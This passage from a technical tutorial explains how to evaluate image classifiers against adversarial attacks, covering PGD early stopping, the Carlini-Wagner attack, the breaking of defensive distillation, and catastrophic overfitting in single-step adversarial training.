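Doldo and colleagues defend the fixed step with an argument that starts from an apparent defect, which is that the attack can move back and forth between the same points. In the last rows of the one-value example above, the value goes from 128 to 126, back to 128 and then to 126 again. The same can happen to a whole picture when one step carries it past a peak on the boundary of the ball, the slopes reverse, and the next step carries it back to where it was.

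When PGD runs without momentum, each picture depends only on the previous one, so if the attack returns to a picture it has already visited, it will repeat the same sequence for the rest of the run. None of the pictures in that loop fooled the network, so continuing the attack won't change the result. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack at that point and count the image as correctly classified. To detect the repeat with little overhead, they store a short numerical fingerprint of each altered picture instead of the picture itself. They also stop as soon as the network makes an error.

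Early stopping gives the same adversarial accuracy as a full run, as the argument implies, but the share of steps it saves varies widely. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it removed about 90% of the steps on four of five networks for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, and 42% on the fifth. On three CIFAR-10 networks it removed 46%, 95% and 96%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it removed about 96% for two networks and less than 2% for the other two, where most of the surviving images had not begun to cycle within 1,000 steps. A cycle can also start late, as in one run on the network of Carmon and colleagues that began alternating between two images only after 845 steps.

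This kind of early stopping does not work with Auto-PGD, because its next move depends on the previous move and the current step size as well as the picture. It also does not suit a network with a random component, which may produce a different gradient when the attack returns to the same picture.

Doldo and colleagues also dispute that Auto-PGD is the stronger attack. They compared the two on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, using cross-entropy loss, a step size of ε/4 for fixed-step PGD and at most 500 steps per image. Fixed-step PGD gave lower accuracy on five networks, by between 7 and 12 points on four of them and by 0.22 points on the fifth. Auto-PGD gave lower accuracy on the other two, by 0.47 and 1.23 points.

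The large gaps are hard to accept as they stand. One of them concerns the network of Carmon and colleagues, which both groups tested at the same ε:

| | Fixed-step PGD, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 61.86% | 61.47% |
| Doldo and colleagues | 62.02% | 69.35% |

The two fixed-step figures nearly agree, while the Auto-PGD figures are almost 8 points apart. The amount of computation doesn't explain this gap, since Croce and Hein used five starts of 100 steps and Doldo and colleagues also ran 500 steps in total on each surviving image. Doldo and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Because a successful attack proves that the network makes an error, the 2020 result shows that Auto-PGD can do far better on this network than it did in 2025. A difference in settings or software seems the most likely cause, and it may also explain the other three large gaps. Without those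 four networks, only three remain in the comparison, and on those the methods finish within about a point of each other.

They also object that the original comparison was unfair to fixed-step PGD, which spent part of each 100-step run repeating a cycle. They are right in principle that a better baseline would jump to a new random start as soon as a cycle appeared, but jumping made little difference in their own experiments. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on any of the seven networks, and on two it made the attack very slightly weaker.

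Both groups' figures support fixed-step PGD with steps of ε/4 as a good first attack on most adversarially trained networks, and early stopping often makes it fast. Doldo and colleagues recommend running it first, but not alone, since slower attacks can then skip every image on which it has already fooled the network. Running Auto-PGD on the remaining images guards against the occasional network for which ε/4 is a poor step size.

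## Running the Carlini-Wagner attack as a test

Unlike PGD, the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack does not work within a fixed budget ε. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the tester compares the size of that change with ε afterwards. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pose the problem for an image x and a chosen wrong class t:

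minimise ‖δ‖ so that the network assigns x + δ to class t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

If any wrong class counts as a success, the tester can run the attack once for each wrong class, which means nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, and keep the smallest change. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, needs only one run, but Carlini and Wagner warn that it is often less accurate.

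### A penalty in place of a constraint

The predicted class jumps abruptly from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the class with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network chooses t. They then add f to the distance, which for the ℓ2 attack gives

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance. Their preferred f compares the logits Z:

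f(x′) = max( max{ Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t } − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

With logits of 4, 2 and 1 and the second class as the target, f is 4 − 2 = 2. It falls to 0 when the target's logit equals the largest other logit. If κ (kappa, the confidence parameter) is 0, f then stays at 0, and only the distance term still matters. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 above the largest other logit, so the attack returns an image that the network misclassifies more confidently but is farther from the original. A tester who wants the smallest distance should set κ to 0. For an untargeted attack, f is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, again with a floor of −κ.

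A simplified case shows what c does. Suppose moving the picture a distance d in the best direction reduces the gap from 2 to 2 − 4d, so the class changes at d = 0.5. With κ = 0, the attack minimises d² + c · max(2 − 4d, 0). If c is 0.1, the minimum is at d = 0.2, where the gap is still 1.2 and the attack has failed. If c is 0.25 or more, the minimum is at d = 0.5, the smallest change that works.

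On real networks, which are not linear, a large c makes the first steps go wherever f falls fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search can settle on an adversarial example much farther from the original input than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it needed larger changes. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they could find with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

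### Keeping the pixels valid

The attack must also keep every value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner do this by searching over a new variable w, which can be any number, and computing the picture from it:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to a w of about 1.10. A w of 2 gives a pixel value of 0.98, and a w of 5 gives 0.99995. A pure white value would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than one half.

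Carlini and Wagner tried two alternatives to the tanh change of variable. Clipping the image after each step, as PGD does, can disturb an optimiser that carries information from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective f can leave the search stuck, because a value far outside the range has a zero gradient. The change of variable is convenient, but the attack's strength doesn't come from it. For the logit objective and a randomly chosen target, the mean ℓ2 distance on MNIST was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside f.

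### The search over c and its cost

For each c, the attack minimises the objective with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each variable based on its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer. An outer search then changes c. For example, a tester attacking one image might multiply c by ten until the attack succeeds, then try the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked.

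| Search | c | Class changed | ℓ2 distance | Smallest distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | no | | none |
| 2 | 0.1 | no | | none |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.55 | yes | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.325 | yes | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.2125 | no | | 0.48 |

A tester using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would count this image as correctly classified after four searches but as an error after the fifth.

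A single run of gradient descent can also end in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore suggest starting from several random points in a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. As with PGD restarts, the tester keeps the best result for each image, which here is the closest adversarial example.

The last step is to round the pixel values to the whole numbers an image file stores. The attack treats these values as continuous, and its changes can be so small that rounding undoes them. Carlini and Wagner round every result before they count it as a success. When rounding makes an example fail, they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this repair never failed in their tests.

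The attack takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner compared objectives using 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each value, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target class. That is enough for 10,000 runs of PGD-20. Many of the 10,000 steps were a precaution, since Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

### Why the ℓ∞ version needs a different penalty

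Replacing the ℓ2 term with ‖δ‖∞ does not work well, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel value has moved by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The gradient of the norm reduces the first change but does not affect the second, which f may increase to 0.51. The next step reduces the second change and may increase the first, so the attack can alternate between them indefinitely without reducing the maximum.

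Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

Here δᵢ is the absolute change to value i. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, the search multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It ends when the attack can no longer succeed with every change below τ. Getting τ from 1 to below 8/255 takes 33 reductions, and along the way the attack also has to search for c, starting with a low value and doubling it after each failure.

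The C&W attack has a modest benefit over simpler methods. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with the easiest target class for each image, its mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for iterated FGSM. With the hardest target class, the distances were 0.019 for C&W and 0.023 for iterated FGSM.

The C&W attack did much worse in a later benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which scored attacks by how closely they matched the smallest distance that any tested attack had found for each image. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ version of C&W scored 62.5%, almost the same as FGSM with a search over ε (62.9%) and far below the best attack, a targeted form of Auto-PGD (97.6%). The ℓ∞ C&W attack also failed to fool the network on 13.8% of images, even with no limit on distance. The benchmark's computation limit put C&W at a disadvantage, because each attack was allowed 2,000 forward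 and backward passes per image, whereas most C&W implementations default to 10,000 steps for each value of c. Still, for a test at ε = 8/255, a tester with limited computation has little reason to prefer ℓ∞ C&W to PGD.

### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap partly by experiment. They tried seven functions f on 1,000 random instances, and the functions ranked in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are their MNIST results with the tanh variable, with mean ℓ2 distances calculated over successful attacks only.

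| Objective | Easiest target: distance | Success | Hardest target: distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities | 4.55 | 80% | 2.93 | 18% |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 4.54 | 77% | 3.09 | 17% |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 5.01 | 86% | 3.55 | 24% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability, rescaled | 1.97 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
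| Gap between logits | 1.94 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 1.96 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The table does not support Carlini and Wagner's description of cross-entropy as the worst performer, since cross-entropy always succeeded and needed only about 1.3 times the distance of the logit gap. They put the difference between best and worst at a factor of three, but the large differences come from the three objectives that use softmax probabilities directly. With the easiest target, the probability shortfall needed about 2.6 times the distance of the logit gap, and between three and four times with clipping in place of tanh.

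A mean distance is meaningful only alongside the attack's success rate, because it covers only the cases in which the attack worked. For the hardest target, the mean distance is 2.93 with the gap between probabilities, less than half the 6.03 with the logit gap, but the attack using probabilities worked in only 18% of cases, presumably the easy ones.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation fits the probability objectives well. As a picture moves towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises roughly in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start and steep near the change of class. They report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, so the distance term has almost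 no effect just when the attack should be reducing distance. For the probability shortfall, the average c in their runs was about a million.

Carlini and Wagner say a similar argument applies to cross-entropy, but this is doubtful. In a targeted attack, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability, so its magnitude is close to its maximum of 1 when p is tiny. The rescaled logarithm of p also did nearly as well as the logit gap. Cross-entropy's weakness is clearer in untargeted attacks, where large logits can mask the gradient.

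### The case of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had looked remarkably successful. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The defender first trains a network whose softmax divides every logit by a temperature T. A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. The defender then relabels the training images with the first network's probabilities and trains a second network of the same shape on them, also at temperature T. At test time, the second network uses T = 1.

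Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixel values, at most 112 per image. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points at every temperature they tried.

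They also reported that the gradients had shrunk, and took this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input. On CIFAR-10 at T = 100, the mean gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

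The gradients were tiny because the logits were large. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the mean sum of the absolute logits on MNIST was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At test time the softmax no longer divides the logits by 100, so the gradient usually rounds to 0, as in the earlier example of multiplying every logit by 100.

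Carlini and Wagner first repaired the old attack by dividing the logits by T before taking the gradient through the softmax, and by slightly changing the rule for choosing pixels. On the distilled network, the repaired attack reached the target class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing an average of 36 pixels. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time, changing an average of 45 pixels, though they caution that they had adapted the attack to the distilled network.

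Carlini and Wagner's new attack succeeded on every image, on both datasets and in all three norms (ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). They counted a success "no matter how much change was required", so this 100% is not directly comparable with the 0.45% success rate, which was measured with a limit of 112 changed values. Against the hardest target class, the ℓ0 version changed an average of 36 pixels on MNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10. Even if all three colour values changed in each CIFAR-10 pixel, the average would be 87 values, so a typical attack stayed within the original limit.

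The distances are also consistent with a small real effect. With a random target, the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the added value as almost nil, which seems a little harsh given the near doubling on CIFAR-10. Their temperature experiment on MNIST is better evidence for their view. Raising T from 1 to 100 made the old attack fail increasingly often, but the correlation between T and the C&W distance was only −0.05. If higher temperatures had made the network more robust, the distance should have grown.

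The attack broke distillation mainly because of its objective. L-BFGS, an older optimiser, had failed on distilled networks with cross-entropy but succeeded with the logit gap. FGSM, however, still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) noted that distillation can be seen as gradient masking. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that much simpler attacks, including a targeted gradient-sign method, could also bypass distillation.

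Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raising κ so that this network misclassified them with high confidence, and then tested them on the distilled network. At κ = 40, all of them fooled it. Between two ordinary networks, κ of about 20 was enough for the examples to transfer.

### Two different tests called "CW"

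In a results table, "CW" can mean either of two tests. One is the minimum-norm attack described so far, usually in its ℓ2 form, which returns a distance for each image. The other is PGD with the CW loss in place of cross-entropy, which works at a fixed ε and returns only success or failure. This PGD test doesn't use the constant c, the search over c or the tanh variable. A row that lists ε and a number of PGD steps almost certainly describes the PGD test, while a row that lists a mean distance or a number of searches over c describes the minimum-norm attack.

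The CW rows in the 2017 tables of Mądry and colleagues report PGD run with the CW loss. On their main CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the CW loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy, so the CW loss gave a slightly weaker attack despite the extra steps. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one start, accuracy was 94.0% with the CW loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy. Setting κ to 50 changed the CW figure only to 93.9%, as expected, because extra confidence doesn't affect accuracy once the class has changed.

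Croce and Hein's later test of the same CIFAR-10 network, described earlier, found a similar gap. Neither result shows how well the full minimum-norm attack would have done, so citing the 46.8% as accuracy under "the C&W attack" would be misleading.

Mądry and colleagues also made adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of each network and tested them on the original. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.7% on examples made with the CW loss and 64.2% on examples made with PGD-7. On MNIST, raising κ to 50 lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 96.4%. This fits the finding on distilled networks that high-confidence examples transfer better, although the effect was much smaller here.

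### Turning distances into accuracy

A minimum-norm attack gives each image a distance d. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, convert the distances into adversarial accuracy at any budget with one formula:

accuracy at ε = (1/n) Σ 1[ d(x) > ε ]

The bracket is 1 when the smallest change found is larger than the budget. An image that the network already misclassifies has a distance of 0. If the attack finds nothing, the distance is infinite and the image counts as correct at every ε. Here are five invented images with their ℓ2 distances:

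| Image | Distance | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | error | error | error |
| 2 | 0.31 | correct | error | error |
| 3 | 0.48 | correct | error | error |
| 4 | 0.74 | correct | correct | error |
| 5 | 1.20 | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 40% | 20% |

One set of C&W attacks gives the accuracy at all three values of ε, and the same count would give it at any other ε. PGD would need a separate run for each ε. However, C&W may use computation on reductions that don't affect the accuracy. For example, reducing image 2's distance from 0.31 to 0.29 changes none of the three results.

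Each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, so each accuracy is also an upper bound. If a better attack reduced image 4's distance from 0.74 to 0.45, accuracy at ε = 0.5 would fall from 40% to 20%, and the other two accuracies would not change. The mean distance is a poor substitute for these accuracies. It is 0.55 for the five images, yet the network fails on three of them at ε = 0.5.

### Common errors

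**Counting success without a distance limit.** In the example above, the attack succeeds on all four images that the network classified correctly, so its success rate is 100%. Reporting this as 0% adversarial accuracy would be wrong at all three budgets. With no limit, an attacker can eventually replace the whole picture, so a tester learns almost nothing about the network from a rate of 100%. Cinà and colleagues treat a rate below 100% as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly.

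**Searching too little over c** leaves the distances too large, and a cap on computation can cause this without the tester noticing. *AttackBench* allows 2,000 passes, enough for about 1,000 steps, so ten searches would get only 100 steps each. A tester can check by doubling the number of searches, then the number of steps, on a sample of images. If the accuracy at the chosen ε falls, the original setting was too weak.

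The tester should save the misclassified picture closest to the original over all steps, all values of c and all starts. As with PGD, the last picture is not always the one to count, and in the Carlini-Wagner attack it may also be farther from the original than an earlier success.

Distances measured on different pixel scales can't be compared directly. Carlini and Wagner give distances for pixel values between 0 and 1. Papernot and colleagues preprocessed CIFAR-10 so that its test values ran from −2.22 to 2.62, a range nearly five times as wide. A distance of 0.5 on that scale is about 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

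**Comparing ℓ2 results with ℓ∞ results.** Neither of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets contains the other. A change that uses the full ℓ∞ budget at every position is far too long for the ℓ2 budget, as the first section showed. An ℓ2 change of length 0.5 can fall entirely on one colour value and move it by about 128 on the stored scale, 16 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8. Carlini and Wagner recommended the ℓ2 attack as the main test because, they argued, a defence that stops it will stop their other attacks. That doesn't justify comparing ℓ2 results directly with ℓ∞ results, and Scionis and colleagues note that a network robust in one norm may be much weaker in another. A tester who has only ℓ2 results can still measure the largest change to any colour value in each adversarial picture. If that change is at most 8/255, the picture is also a valid error for the ℓ∞ test. A larger change doesn't show whether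 an ℓ∞ attack would succeed.

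## Matching the attack to the way the network was trained

A tester can match an attack to a network's training by using the same norm and ε, by making the test attack at least as strong as the training attack, or by running the same test attack on every network in a comparison. These are all good practice, but rerunning the training attack unchanged is not.

One reason to test with the same norm and ε used in training is that the inner maximisation in the training objective covers only the set S of allowed changes. A network trained at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm has therefore had no training on larger changes. An error at 16/255 is real, but it doesn't show that the training failed. Using the training ε also stops a tester from choosing, after seeing the results, the ε that makes a favoured network look best.

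The test attack should be at least as strong as the training attack because it has fewer chances to succeed on each image. Mądry and colleagues gave each image only one random start per training update, reasoning that the image gets a new start the next time it comes up. Over 100 passes through the data, each image gets 100 starts, although the weights change in between. A test attack runs against only the final weights, with whatever steps and restarts the tester chooses. An attack that takes little compute may therefore be good enough for training but too weak for testing.

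Testers should run the same attack on every network they compare, because a weaker attack gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy, which can reverse a ranking. Beyond this minimum, they can add attacks designed for a particular network, since any error those attacks find is genuine.

### Why the training attack is the wrong test

Training adjusts the weights until the training attack stops succeeding. If the same attack then fails in the test, the network may be robust, or it may have adapted to that one method of searching. Single-step training shows how large the difference can be. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 architecture in three ways and tested each network at 8/255:

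| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network scores 39 points higher than the PGD-trained one under FGSM, but it classifies no examples correctly under PGD, which is worse than the network with no defence.

The FGSM-trained network also did better on attacked images than on clean ones, as did a narrower network, which scored 90.9% under FGSM and 87.4% on clean images. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking, a term from earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. FGSM uses the true label and, for given weights, makes only one altered version of each image. The pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values can carry information about the label, and the network can learn to recognise that pattern instead of the object in the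 picture.

Training can also bend the loss so that FGSM lands somewhere harmless. Take an invented network with two classes, where a loss above 0.69 means an error, and follow the loss as one pixel value increases:

| Change to the value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The loss slopes upwards at the original image, so FGSM with ε = 8 raises the value by 8. At that point the loss is only 0.10 and the network answers correctly. PGD with steps of 2 finds an error on its first step. FGSM training would not remove that error, because it computes the loss only at a change of 8, where the loss is already low.

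According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), adversarial training produces robustness when the training perturbations come close to maximising the loss. In the example, FGSM falls far short of maximising the loss. The paper also shows, formally and in experiments, that a network with a sharply curved loss of this kind can be a global minimum of the single-step training problem. A network can therefore solve that problem perfectly and have almost no robustness.

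When ε is small enough, the loss is close to linear across the ball, and Mądry and colleagues consider FGSM a reasonable training attack in that case. Training with more steps also helps. The network trained on PGD-7 loses only 4.2 points when the test changes from PGD-7 to PGD-20, but that is still enough to reverse a close ranking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training remains attractive because it is cheap, and it can work well for many epochs (passes through the training data) before it fails. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed adding a random start. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the method as follows:

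δ₀ = a random value between −ε and ε for each colour value

δ₁ = δ₀ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ₀, y)), clipped to between −ε and ε

The network is no longer trained on a single altered version of each image, which makes the attack harder to memorise. Wong and colleagues reported robustness comparable to that of PGD-trained networks, even under strong attacks.

The random start does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks but still resists single-step ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10 in a network trained with random-start FGSM. The first column shows results for the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, and the second shows results at the end of training.

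| Test | Best checkpoint | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54.69% | 80.80% |
| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| PGD-10 | 26.01% | 0.00% |
| PGD-50 | 17.85% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0.00% |

The analysis of the collapse uses a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, which probably explains why accuracy was low even at the best checkpoint. A tester who used only clean images and FGSM would conclude that the network had improved enormously. The best checkpoint is not very reliable either, since its accuracy under AutoAttack is less than half its accuracy under PGD-10.

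In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the collapse to local non-linearity. In a network that hasn't collapsed, the gradients at different points in the ball point in similar directions, so the gradient at one point approximates the others reasonably well. When the gradients stop aligning, the single step moves in the wrong direction. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss to keep the gradients aligned.

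Later measurements fit this explanation. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM at 8/255, and its PGD-10 accuracy on a validation set fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches to compare the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. Between two successive checkpoints, the cosine between these directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Over the same interval, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

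At a finer resolution, the cosine declined over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. This order suggests that the misalignment helps cause the collapse, though the misalignment could also be an early symptom of something else.

Pan also tested the network with PGD-3, using steps of 2/255. As the network collapsed, its accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86%. PGD-3 takes more steps than the attack used in training, but its three steps can move a value by only 6/255 when the budget is 8/255. The gradients it followed had also become misleading. A slightly longer version of the training attack may therefore not be strong enough to test a particular network.

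### Recent work on causes and cures

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a warning sign of the collapse. On a few images, the training attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. This happens in the one-value example above, where FGSM reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.10. As a remedy, the paper proposes a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that discourages these abnormal examples.

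Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a trigger pattern to its training images. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, which they describe as a weak trigger, and that the network develops a separate pathway for recognising it. This resembles label leaking and would explain why FGSM accuracy rises during the collapse. However, they also found that the perturbation directions for different classes were distinct in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. This fits their explanation less well, since a separate pattern for each class would suggest distinct directions.

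Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return. Zhao and colleagues therefore also penalise weights far from their layer's average, and report that this keeps training stable.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to the network forgetting features that several classes share. The paper's measure of how much the network uses these features drops sharply after the collapse. However, the forgetting could easily be a result of the collapse, since a network that recognises the perturbation needs these features less.

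During training, Pan kept a running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and measured the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy along the way. Along the paths that ended in a collapsed network, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its PGD-10 accuracy. Pan's explanation is that, with so little slope in the training loss, training does almost nothing to move the weights back.

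The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan therefore checks PGD-10 accuracy after each epoch and replaces the current weights with the averaged ones whenever accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. Pan applied this to a single-step method with extra loss terms. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, but Pan points out that four successes are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also depend on PGD-10 detecting the collapse, and one collapsed run kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images while its robustness on the test images disappeared.

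The resets do not rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

*SORA* (2026) groups the main earlier fixes into random starts, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's paper includes AutoAttack results for many of them, taken from a benchmark Pan co-wrote. All the networks were selected by PGD-10 accuracy on a validation set, which is why even those trained with plain FGSM score well above zero.

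| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Regulariser against abnormal examples | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% |
| NuAT (a penalty on the logits) | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

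Several fixes for collapse work on CIFAR-10 but do much worse on other datasets. NuAT scores within half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 but only about half as high on the other two datasets. The regulariser's standard deviation across runs on Tiny-ImageNet was 11.65 points, larger than its mean, so at least one run must have gone very badly. Random-start FGSM also varied considerably on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a single-step method is safe from collapse.

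Pan's method does well on all three datasets, but only partly because of the resets, which never took effect on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The gains on those two datasets came from the rebalanced loss terms.

### When the ranking depends on ε

Single-step training that avoids collapse can still produce a different kind of network from multi-step training. Goodwin and colleagues compared the two in the ℓ2 norm by training 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1.0, using either one step of length 1.5ε or seven steps with a combined length of 2.5ε. On two GPUs, single-step training took 2.9 hours and seven-step training took 9.1 hours. They repeated the comparison with ε = 3.0 on a version of ImageNet that has fewer, broader classes.

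Both kinds of network were then tested with PGD-20, using ten restarts and a range of perturbation budgets ε. This attack is the same for both and stronger than either training attack, so the comparison is well matched in those two respects. The result still depended on ε, with the single-step networks more accurate under small perturbations and the seven-step networks more accurate under large ones.

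This is probably a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. At a very small ε, adversarial accuracy is close to clean accuracy, and training with a weaker attack usually reduces clean accuracy less. As ε grows, training on harder examples matters more. Goodwin and colleagues call the seven-step networks more robust because of their results at the larger values of ε.

A tester who reported only one perturbation budget ε could rank either network first, depending on the value chosen. The training ε is the best choice for a headline figure because both networks were trained with it. A robustness curve, which plots adversarial accuracy against ε, would show where the ranking changes.

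### Networks trained with a different loss

A test attack's loss needs to be chosen as carefully as its number of steps, because many defences add terms to the training loss or replace cross-entropy. A network trained this way can resist PGD on cross-entropy and still fail against PGD on the CW loss.

Large logits can cause this by making the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero, as in the earlier example of multiplying every logit by 100. With two classes, let m be the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the other. Ignoring the sign, the cross-entropy loss changes with m at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.12 when m is 2 and about 0.000000002 when m is 20. The CW loss changes at a rate of 1 for every value of m. A training loss that rewards large gaps between logits can therefore weaken attacks that use cross-entropy without moving the decision boundaries.

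The CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, described earlier, is the clearest measured case. Its training loss acts on the position of the decision boundary. When Croce and Hein switched PGD from cross-entropy to the CW loss, the network's accuracy fell by nearly half.

Other cases are easy to misread. FGSM-MEP is a single-step method that starts each attack from an accumulated record of earlier perturbations. It also adds a term to the training loss:

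β · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

Here f gives the network's outputs, and β sets the weight of a penalty on the difference between the outputs before and after the attack step. Zhao and colleagues tested a collapsed FGSM-MEP network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 80.03% under FGSM, 11.40% under PGD-10, 3.48% under C&W and 0.08% under AutoAttack. PGD-50 reduced accuracy to 3.74%, almost as low as C&W, so most of the difference between PGD-10 and C&W came from the extra steps rather than the CW objective.

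To isolate the effect of the loss, a tester has to keep everything else the same, including the number of steps, the step size and the starts, as Croce and Hein did.

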